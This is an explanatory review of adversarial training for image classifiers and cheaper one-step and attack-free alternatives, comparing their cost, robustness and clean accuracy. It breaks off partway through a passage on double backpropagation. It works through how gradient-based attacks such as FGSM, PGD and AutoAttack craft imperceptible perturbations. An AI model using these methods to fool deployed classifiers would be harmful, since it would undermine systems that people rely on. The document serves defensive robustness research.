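# Non-iterative alternatives to adversarial training: their cost, robustness and accuracy

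## What is adversarial training, and why is it expensive?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An ordinary classifier can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly, but get all of them wrong after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training generates such altered pictures while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly.

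Few defences have held up as well as adversarial training, but it takes a lot of computation. Making a good tampered picture takes several runs through the network, and training needs new pictures at every update. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) still rank the method among the leading defences, but say the computation it requires keeps it from being used on large datasets and deep networks.

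Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the repeated attack. Some methods attack each picture only once. Others penalise the network for reacting strongly to small input changes, train it on maps of the pixels that drive its predictions, or have it imitate a network that is already robust. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) reports higher accuracy than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, in 10 to 20 percent of the training time. Judging such a claim requires knowing which attack was used to measure robustness and what the training time includes.

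### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier takes an image x as a list of numbers, computes one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. (Papers on robustness loosely call each number a pixel.) ImageNet, the large benchmark, has 1,000 classes and much bigger images.

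Gradient descent trains the classifier in small updates. In each update, a forward pass runs a batch of images through the network to produce scores, and a loss L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. A backward pass then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can use the same backward pass, but keeps the weights fixed and continues the pass down to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. It shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. The method assumes that the attacker has the whole network, including its weights. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that this assumption is realistic, because an attacker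 who can only query a network can train a substitute and attack that instead.

Without a limit, an attacker could simply paste a truck over the cat. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the most that the attacker may change any single pixel value, though any number of pixels may change. On CIFAR-10 the standard budget is 8/255, so each value may move up or down by as many as 8 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet the budget is usually 4/255. The allowed perturbations δ fill a square around the original image if it has two pixel values, a cube if it has three, and a 3,072-dimensional box if it is a CIFAR-10 image. This box is called the L∞ ball. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure captures human eyesight exactly.

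An adversarial example is an image x + δ inside the budget that the network misclassifies. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a named attack within a named budget. For an ordinary network, the gap between the two is nearly as large as possible. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 to 95.01 percent clean accuracy and measured 0.00 percent robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Newer architectures do no better by themselves. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a modern vision transformer with 84.19 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet and found 0.00 percent robust accuracy even at a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level per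 pixel.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. The standard form of adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, puts a maximum inside that average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over training images x with labels y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε must hold for every pixel i. The inner maximum gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget for the current weights, and the outer minimum gives weights for which even that perturbation does little harm.

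This objective is attractive because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the loss is small at the worst point of the box, it is small everywhere in the box, so no attack within the budget can succeed. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and an attack that increases the loss step by step may stop at one below the maximum.

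Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting an uphill search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The searches ended in different places but reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss than their search does, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist. For the outer half of the problem, they acknowledged that Danskin's theorem, which justifies updating the weights at the worst-case image, requires a smoother loss and an exact maximum. Real training has neither, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

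### One step of projected gradient descent

The uphill search is called projected gradient descent, PGD for short, and PGD-k means k steps of it. (On the attacker's side it is really ascent.) It keeps a current perturbation δ, usually starting from random values inside the box, and repeats one update:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε )

In their CIFAR-10 experiments Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with a step size α of 2/255 and a budget ε of 8/255. One step then goes like this:

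1. The attack runs the perturbed image x + δ forward through the network and computes the loss.
2. A backward pass gives the input gradient at that image.
3. The attack discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its sign, plus or minus.
4. Every pixel moves by 2 levels in the direction of its sign.
5. Any pixel that has left the budget goes back to the edge of it. This is the projection. If a pixel already stood 7 levels above its original value and moves up 2, it arrives at 9, and clipping returns it to 8.

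Implementations also keep the image within the valid brightness range. Seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel 14 levels, nearly the full width of the box, so the starting point does little to limit the search.

After the last step, the training procedure runs the finished adversarial examples through the network once more, forward and backward, and this time updates the weights. It can't generate the examples once and reuse them, because each one exploits the weights at the time it was made, and the weights change with every update. The procedure therefore has to repeat all the steps for every batch, which is why adversarial training takes so much computation.

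### The linear approximation and the one-step attack

The alternatives to PGD mostly lean on a single piece of elementary calculus. Close to any point, a smooth function looks like a tilted plane. Write g for the input gradient ∇L(x). Then for a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩, where ⟨g, δ⟩ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

L(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while each δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Every pixel has its own term in that sum and does not affect the others, so one can settle them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), and the loss rises by

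ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version, in which a different kind of budget leads to a different norm. For instance, if the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

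The perturbation ε · sign(g) comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one full-sized step. PGD takes smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient for each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used this sum to explain why such tiny changes do so much damage. Take a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient entries all have size 0.01, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, changing one pixel value can raise the loss by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them in the directions that increase the loss raises it by about 0.96. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the loss would typically change by less than 0.02. This is why a network can withstand random noise but fail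 completely against an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

A classifier that takes two pixels as input can illustrate the whole calculation. Suppose it computes the score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 and answers "cat" when z is positive. For an image of a cat with pixels x = (0.6, 0.4), the score is 2.4 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the answer is correct, but barely. With the usual loss for such a model, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss is 0.598 and its gradient with respect to the input is about (−1.80, 1.35). The signs of the gradient show that darkening the first pixel or brightening the second would raise the loss.

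Let the budget be ε = 0.05. FGSM sets δ = (−0.05, +0.05), and the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.05 × (1.80 + 1.35) ≈ 0.158. The tampered image is (0.55, 0.45), its score is 2.2 − 1.35 − 1 = −0.15, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". The other corners of the square are harmless:

| Change to (x₁, x₂) | Loss by the linear approximation | True loss | Still "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
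| (−0.05, +0.05), FGSM | 0.756 | 0.771 | No |
| (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.621 | 0.621 | Yes |
| (+0.05, +0.05) | 0.576 | 0.576 | Yes |
| (+0.05, −0.05) | 0.441 | 0.455 | Yes |

The approximation finds exactly the right direction, though its estimate of the damage is slightly off. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a model of this simple kind (logistic regression), FGSM always finds the worst point of the box. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 percent on clean images to 99 percent.

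Deep networks are not this simple, and the evidence on how well the linear approximation holds for them is mixed. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the linear term dominated the others. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly how networks behave along the line from an image to its FGSM version. These networks are made of many flat pieces joined together, and the image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, with more bends between them than in a random direction. Both findings can be true, since a surface can bend many times and still keep roughly the same slope. But the slope can also change, and an attack that checks it only once can miss a point of higher loss that PGD would reach.

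### Counting the cost

Nearly all the work in training consists of runs through the network, so a natural unit of compute is the network pass, one forward or one backward run of a batch. An ordinary weight update takes 2 passes, one of each kind. Each PGD step also takes 2, so k steps followed by a weight update take 2k + 2, or 2(k + 1), passes per batch.

| Training | Passes per batch | Relative to ordinary training |
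|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD-7 | 16 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 22 | 11 |

Shafahi and colleagues give the same ratio, roughly k + 1. Some sources give k instead. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), for example, counts only the attack steps and leaves out the final update. For PGD-7, training is seven times slower by this count and eight times slower by the other.

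The measured increase in training time tends to be slightly smaller than expected from the number of forward-backward passes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed PGD-3 at 3.9 times ordinary training, compared with an expected 4. The training times that Shafahi and colleagues report for PGD-7 give a ratio of 6.9, compared with an expected 8.

One reason is that some passes take more arithmetic than others. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in computing, a backward pass in a typical deep network takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. At nearly every layer, the backward pass computes derivatives with respect to the layer's input, which the layer beneath needs, and derivatives with respect to the layer's weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight derivatives. If the software skips them, an attack step takes about 2 units of arithmetic (1 forward,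 1 backward) and a weight update takes 3. PGD-7 then takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 units, or 5.7 times the 3 units of ordinary training. If the software computes the weight derivatives anyway, the ratio is 8 again. Loading and preparing the images also takes time, but this happens once per batch however many attack steps follow.

Differences in the training recipe cause much more confusion. Wong and colleagues used a different network, fewer sweeps through the data and lower-precision arithmetic to get PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 down to 69 minutes, compared with nearly 5,000 for an earlier run. None of these changes affects the number of passes per batch. A comparison in minutes therefore means little unless both methods use the same network, hardware and recipe, and a comparison in passes also requires the same number of updates.

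The total amount of computation required puts people off adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues report that the first groups to train this way on ImageNet used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

Adversarial training can also require a larger network and lower accuracy on unmodified images, and counting passes captures neither effect. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything and end up giving every image the same label, so they made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. That wide network reached 95.2 percent accuracy on unmodified images after ordinary training and 87.3 percent after adversarial training. A method that avoided this loss would be useful even if it saved no time.

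### The attacks behind the reported numbers

A robust accuracy can only be interpreted if the attack is named. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, because a stronger attack may be found later. Four attacks are used repeatedly, and they range roughly from weak to strong.

FGSM takes only one step, which makes it the weakest of the four attacks. PGD-k gets stronger as k grows, with diminishing returns. Most papers report PGD-10 or PGD-20.

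C&W is named after Carlini and Wagner, who designed the original attacks to break a defence called defensive distillation and succeeded on every image they tried. In tables of robust accuracy, the label often refers to a simpler attack, PGD with their loss, which directly compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong ones.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

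The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 gives a feel for the differences. All the attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the last figure is Croce and Hein's:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD-7 | 50.0 |
| PGD-20 | 45.8 |
| C&W loss, 30 steps | 46.8 |
| AutoAttack | 44.0 |

About one image in ten is classified correctly under FGSM but misclassified under PGD-20, which is a fair measure of what an attack misses by computing the gradient only once. C&W lowers accuracy slightly less than PGD-20 here, so the ranking is not strict. AutoAttack lowers accuracy only a little below the PGD-20 figure, whereas many other defences lost far more under it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them, the drop was more than 10 points.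 The cause was often gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a weak network look robust.

### Non-iterative and attack-free methods

A non-iterative method, in the strict sense, runs no multi-step attack inside its training loop. Attack-free methods are the subset that train on no adversarial examples at all. Training on FGSM examples, which takes 4 passes per batch, is non-iterative but not attack-free. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) tests an attack-free method, which trains the network only on the original images and adds a term to the loss to shape the network's input gradients.

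Published tables use the term "non-iterative" more loosely. Sarkar and colleagues list their own method under "Non-Iterative Methods" together with SADS, which trains on one-step adversarial examples, and the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues. Free training is hard to classify because it has no separate attack loop but closely resembles a multi-step attack spread across several updates. It uses the same batch several times in a row, updating the weights each time and carrying the perturbation over from one repeat to the next. Methods labelled "non-iterative" in such a table can therefore still involve attacks during training, so the table may be comparing quite different kinds of method.

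Attack-free training can still take a lot of compute. Ganz and colleagues' loss contains one input gradient for every class, so ten per image on CIFAR-10, and each gradient needs a backward pass.

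## How much can be saved by attacking with a single step?

One-step adversarial training makes each adversarial example with a single gradient step. It takes 4 network passes per batch, compared with 16 for PGD-7 and 22 for PGD-10, so it needs 18 to 25 percent of the computation. That is close to the 10 to 20 percent of training time that Sarkar and colleagues report for their method. An attack-free method needs at least the 2 passes of ordinary training, so it can at best halve the computation of one-step training, which is little reason to use it if it is less robust.

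For several years nobody had to make this comparison, because one-step training didn't work. Networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD. Two papers, from 2019 and 2020, described fixes that required little computation.

### Free adversarial training

The backward pass that updates the weights can continue down to the pixels for very little extra work, and it then gives the input gradient too. Shafahi and colleagues designed free adversarial training around this, so that one backward pass serves both the optimiser and the attack. For each batch, the procedure repeats these steps m times:

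1. The batch goes forward and backward through the network with its current perturbation δ. The backward pass gives both the weight gradient and the input gradient.
2. The optimiser updates the weights.
3. The perturbation moves by a full ε along the sign of the input gradient, and clipping returns it to the budget.

Each batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. Repeating each batch m times would make training m times longer, so Shafahi and colleagues cut the number of passes through the data by a factor of m.

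With m = 8, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.8 percent, a point higher than for PGD-7, and clean accuracy was about a point lower. With m = 2, accuracy under PGD-20 was only 33.9 percent. On ImageNet, free training took two days on four GPUs.

With m = 8, free training takes eight gradient steps in a row on each image, so researchers disagree on whether to call it non-iterative. Teymourian and colleagues classify it as single-step with replay, whereas Pan and Yao (2026) classify it as a multi-step approximation in *FastAT Benchmark*, a comparison of more than twenty fast methods.

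### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues noticed that free training differs from plain FGSM training in where the attack starts. FGSM starts at the original image, while free training starts from an old perturbation that belonged to other images. There is no reason for that old perturbation to suit the new batch, so they guessed that any starting point other than zero would do. They dropped the replay and used random noise:

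δ ← random values between −ε and ε

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε )

Training then updates the weights as usual on x + δ. This tiny change had a large effect. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255, all obtained with the same techniques for speeding up training. The test attack is PGD-50 with ten random restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-50 (%) | Minutes |
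|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 21 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their method is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the original PGD-7 network's 45.8 percent, but their method is 4.6 points behind PGD-7 trained with the same recipe. The result was still remarkable for 12 minutes of training, and most later work on one-step attacks builds on it.

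The two zeros in the table are more worrying. A somewhat larger step improved robustness, and a still larger one destroyed it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, documented it by training a ResNet-18 (a standard mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Training went well for about 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Then accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45 to 0.5 percent within a single epoch. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent and the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the failure did not show in the training loss.

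In some cases the network does better on attacked images than on clean ones. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy was 36.6 percent on clean images, 88.2 percent on FGSM images and 0.01 percent under PGD-10. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a trace of the label, and a network can learn to recognise that trace instead of the object. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly groups the failure with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger.

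*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes what the network loses in the collapse more than it explains why. After the collapse, the network had almost completely stopped relying on features that are useful for several classes at once.

Slightly stronger attacks don't reliably reveal the collapse in robustness. Pan found that during the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86 percent while PGD-10 defeated the network, a clear case of gradient masking.

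### Why a curved loss defeats a single step

FGSM relies on the linear approximation of the loss. Suppose instead that the loss along the FGSM direction, t brightness levels away from the original image, is

L(t) = 0.5 + 0.4t − 0.05t²

The slope at the original image is 0.4 per level, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 3.7 at the edge of the budget, t = 8. The true loss there is 0.5, the same as at the original image. The loss peaks at 1.3 at t = 4. The network gives the correct label a probability of 61 percent at both ends but only 27 percent at the peak. FGSM steps past the peak and produces an image that the network still classifies correctly. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches the peak in two steps.

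Once the loss has this shape, training makes it worse, because each update lowers the loss at t = 8, where it is already low, and does nothing to lower the peak.

Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a network that had collapsed. When they varied the FGSM step size at test time, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to attacks that always use the same distance. This fits the table above. FGSM from zero moves every pixel by exactly 8 levels, and so does a random start with a step of 16 levels, because even a pixel that starts at −8 reaches +8 and clipping stops the others there. With a step of 10, a pixel can end up anywhere from 2 to 8 levels in the direction of the step, which gives the training examples some variety.

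That variety isn't always enough. When Teymourian and colleagues used Wong and colleagues' method to train a wider network on CIFAR-10, the network ended with 92.1 percent accuracy under FGSM and 0.0 percent under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack also fell to zero for three of the four convolutional networks they tried.

### Gradient alignment, larger noise and adaptive steps

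GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalises the curvature directly. It adds a term to the loss on the one-step examples:

1. Compute the input gradient at the original image.
2. Add random noise within the budget and compute the input gradient there too.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
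4. Add λ(1 − cosine) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the gradient keeps its direction across the whole box, the step direction FGSM chooses at one point is right everywhere in the box. In the example above, the slope at t = 8 is −0.4, opposite in sign to the slope at the start, so these two points would incur the maximum penalty.

GradAlign's penalty contains gradients, so training has to differentiate a gradient, which takes a lot of time and memory. Teymourian and colleagues count only 5 passes per batch for GradAlign, but it is much slower in practice than one would expect from that count. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 32 minutes for Wong and colleagues' method. On Tiny ImageNet it took 10 hours, longer than the 7.9 hours of PGD training.

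N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues (2022), gets about the same robustness as GradAlign with almost no extra computation. It draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget, takes one step, and does not clip the result. With a budget of 8 levels, noise of up to 16 and a step of 8, a pixel can end up 24 levels from its original value. Clipping would put half of all pixels at exactly 8 levels in the direction of the step, removing much of the variety the noise adds. Although the training examples may lie outside the budget, the test attacks must stay inside it. In the benchmark, N-FGSM reached 47.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack in 32 minutes, while GradAlign reached 48.0 percent.

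Another option is to change the length of the step. If the peak is at t = 4, the attack should move 4 levels. FGSM-CKPT tries several fractions of the full step, each with its own forward pass, and trains on the one that lowers accuracy most. ATAS adapts the step using the size of the gradient. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ATAS was much less robust than N-FGSM, with 37.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 44.0, but its clean accuracy was 8 points higher.

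### SORA and the best step size

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, estimates the best step from the curvature. Write p for sign(g), the FGSM direction, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A quadratic approximation gives

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

If the loss curves downwards along p, this is highest at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H for a deep network is far too expensive. But the weight update already runs a backward pass at the attacked image, and continuing it to the pixels gives the gradient there, g′. The change from g to g′ contains the curvature, and substituting it gives

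α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁)

The fraction pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. In the example it is −0.4 / 0.4 = −1, so α* = 8 / 2 = 4, which is exactly the peak.

In practice SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, averages the slope ratio over recent batches, and applies the result to the next batch. It caps α* at twice the budget ε and draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value, so the average step is at most about ε. SORA still takes 4 passes per batch.

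On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step size makes little difference. The loss was close enough to linear that SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for N-FGSM and 46.2 percent for PGD-10 training.

The main evidence for SORA comes from PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue. N-FGSM collapsed to 1.9 percent on this set, while SORA reached 35.5. Removing the step-size rule cut SORA's PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6 to 17.2 percent. Teymourian and colleagues tuned SORA's settings on PathMNIST itself, which gives it an advantage. They also searched for better settings for several rivals, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without losing accuracy elsewhere. On TissueMNIST, another medical set, N-FGSM scored slightly higher than SORA, 48.2 percent to 47.1.

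PathMNIST is also where one-step attacks fall furthest behind multi-step ones. PGD-10 training reached 50.7 percent, 15 points more than SORA. Even PGD-2, which takes 6 passes, reached 40.8 percent. On data like this, a second step would be worth the extra computation.

### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack as it is and change the loss. Let z be the network's class scores for the clean image and z + d its scores for the attacked one. The usual loss is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature is never more than ½ in any direction. It follows that

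L(z + d) ≤ L(z) + d · (q − y) + ¼‖d‖²

Here q is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In a two-class example, the first class is correct and an attack changes the clean scores (1, 0) to (0, 1). The true loss after the attack is 1.313, and the bound is quite tight at 0.313 + 0.538 + 0.5 = 1.351.

Training then minimises the right-hand side. L(z) rewards accuracy on clean images, and the other two terms penalise changes in the scores, especially changes that raise the loss. The extra work is mainly running the clean image through the network as well. For N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the new loss raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2 to 47.0 percent and training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. GradAlign and PGD training each gained 1.6 points, so the bound does not close the gap between single-step and multi-step training.

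Adding the new loss to Wong and colleagues' random-start method lowered accuracy from 43.3 to 38.5 percent. According to You and Lee, this attack often produces poor examples, so the new loss smooths the network around the wrong points. The bound does have this weakness, because it holds only for the perturbation the attack found. If the attack overshoots the point where the loss peaks, the bound doesn't limit the loss at that peak.

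### Catastrophic overfitting as weight drift

Curvature explains why FGSM fails once the loss is curved, but not why training doesn't straighten the loss again, given that the network was robust an epoch earlier. Pan's paper addresses this second question.

Many training recipes keep a running average of the weights, which here moves 0.05 percent of the way towards the current weights after every batch. Pan saved both the current and the averaged weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44 to 11 percent with the current weights. Accuracy with the averaged weights stayed at 44 to 46 percent throughout the collapse.

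Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the attack at each point. After the collapse, this movement removed 69 to 77 percent of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5 percent. Gradient descent only corrects movements that raise the training loss, and this one barely changes it, so the weights can drift out of the robust region uncorrected. This is compatible with the curvature account, since the one-step attack's failure to find the peak is why the training loss barely changes.

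The proposed remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and to replace the weights with their average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this safeguard with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the safeguard collapsed to about 7.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four runs with it avoided collapse and averaged 50.45 percent.

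The evidence for the guard is weaker than those totals suggest, because it acted in only one of the four runs. One of the runs that had collapsed without it survived the second time by luck, without any reset. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53 percent. The guard is also sensitive to its threshold. When Pan raised it from 8 to 10 points, the reset came an epoch later and the run ended at 7.9 percent. The guard doesn't work for plain FGSM training either, because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan's measurements of the drift seem more reliable than the evidence for the guard.

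### How close one step comes to many

Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the fairest comparison available, because every method uses the same network, recipe and data. All figures below except the times are percentages, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. NuAT and LIET are both one-step methods. NuAT adds a penalty on score differences across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information from training. The last row comes from Pan's later paper, which uses the same protocol.

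| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 | 26.9 | 19.8 |
| Free | 75.2 | 44.3 | 33 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 32 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 94 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 32 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
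| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 49 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 43 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| Pan's method with guard | 79.7 | 50.5 | 63 | 27.2 | 20.5 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on the version of PGD training. Their plain version reaches only 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10, and weight averaging adds 6 points. The one-step methods also use averaging, so they should be compared with the averaged version. LIET is within half a point of it on all three datasets and takes 33 to 40 percent of the time. NuAT does equally well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the harder datasets. Pan's method matches or slightly beats averaged PGD training in a little over half the time. However, Pan chose its CIFAR-100 settings from a sweep that reports AutoAttack scores, so its quarter-point lead there means little.

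Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1 to 7 points lower with the one-step methods than with PGD and averaging. The one-step methods save time, but they don't remove the loss of accuracy on ordinary images that makes adversarial training unattractive.

Single-step methods also depend on a multi-step attack for validation. The benchmark runs PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch and keeps the weights that do best, which is why plain FGSM training scores 37.3 percent there and not zero. The check adds only about 11 percent to the passes of a single-step method, and without it a collapsed run would go unnoticed.

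## Is it enough to make the input gradient small?

The simplest attack-free method adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss. If the loss hardly changes when any pixel changes slightly, an attacker limited to small changes can do little damage. This gradient penalty needs only the original images, so the network has no training attack to overfit to. For years it had a reputation as a weak defence. In 2024 it came close to adversarial training on ImageNet, but only for networks built from smooth functions.

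### The penalty as a predicted worst case

Under the linear approximation, the most damaging perturbation within the budget raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. Substituting this for the inner maximum of adversarial training leaves an ordinary minimisation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁ ]

The bracketed term is the loss that the approximation predicts at the worst point of the box. Training lowers this predicted loss without constructing the adversarial image. For the two-pixel cat classifier, the predicted loss is the 0.756 that the approximation gave for the FGSM image, slightly below the true worst case of 0.771.

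The penalty is also closely related to FGSM training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss. To first order that average is L + (ε/2)‖g‖₁, which amounts to a gradient penalty of half the strength. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks. Gradient penalties, FGSM training and PGD-7 training all gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the choice between the L1 and Euclidean norms in the penalty made little difference. But their test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5 percent of its range, or about 1.3/255. The linear approximation is most accurate for such small changes, so we can't infer much from this result about robustness at 8/255.

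### Double backpropagation

As with GradAlign, training has to differentiate a gradient. Drucker and Le Cun worked out a procedure for this in the early 1990s and called it double backpropagation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, which consists of the forward pass followed by the backward pass. One update goes like this:

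1. A forward pass computes the class scores and the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient, and the software adds up the absolute values of its entries.
3. A third pass differentiates the operations of step 2. It starts from the penalty and runs from the pixels up to the scores.
4. A fourth pass differentiates the operations of step 1, from the scores back down. This is necessary because the input gradient depends on the activations that the forward pass produced.
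5. An ordinary backward pass gives the weight derivatives of the classification loss.

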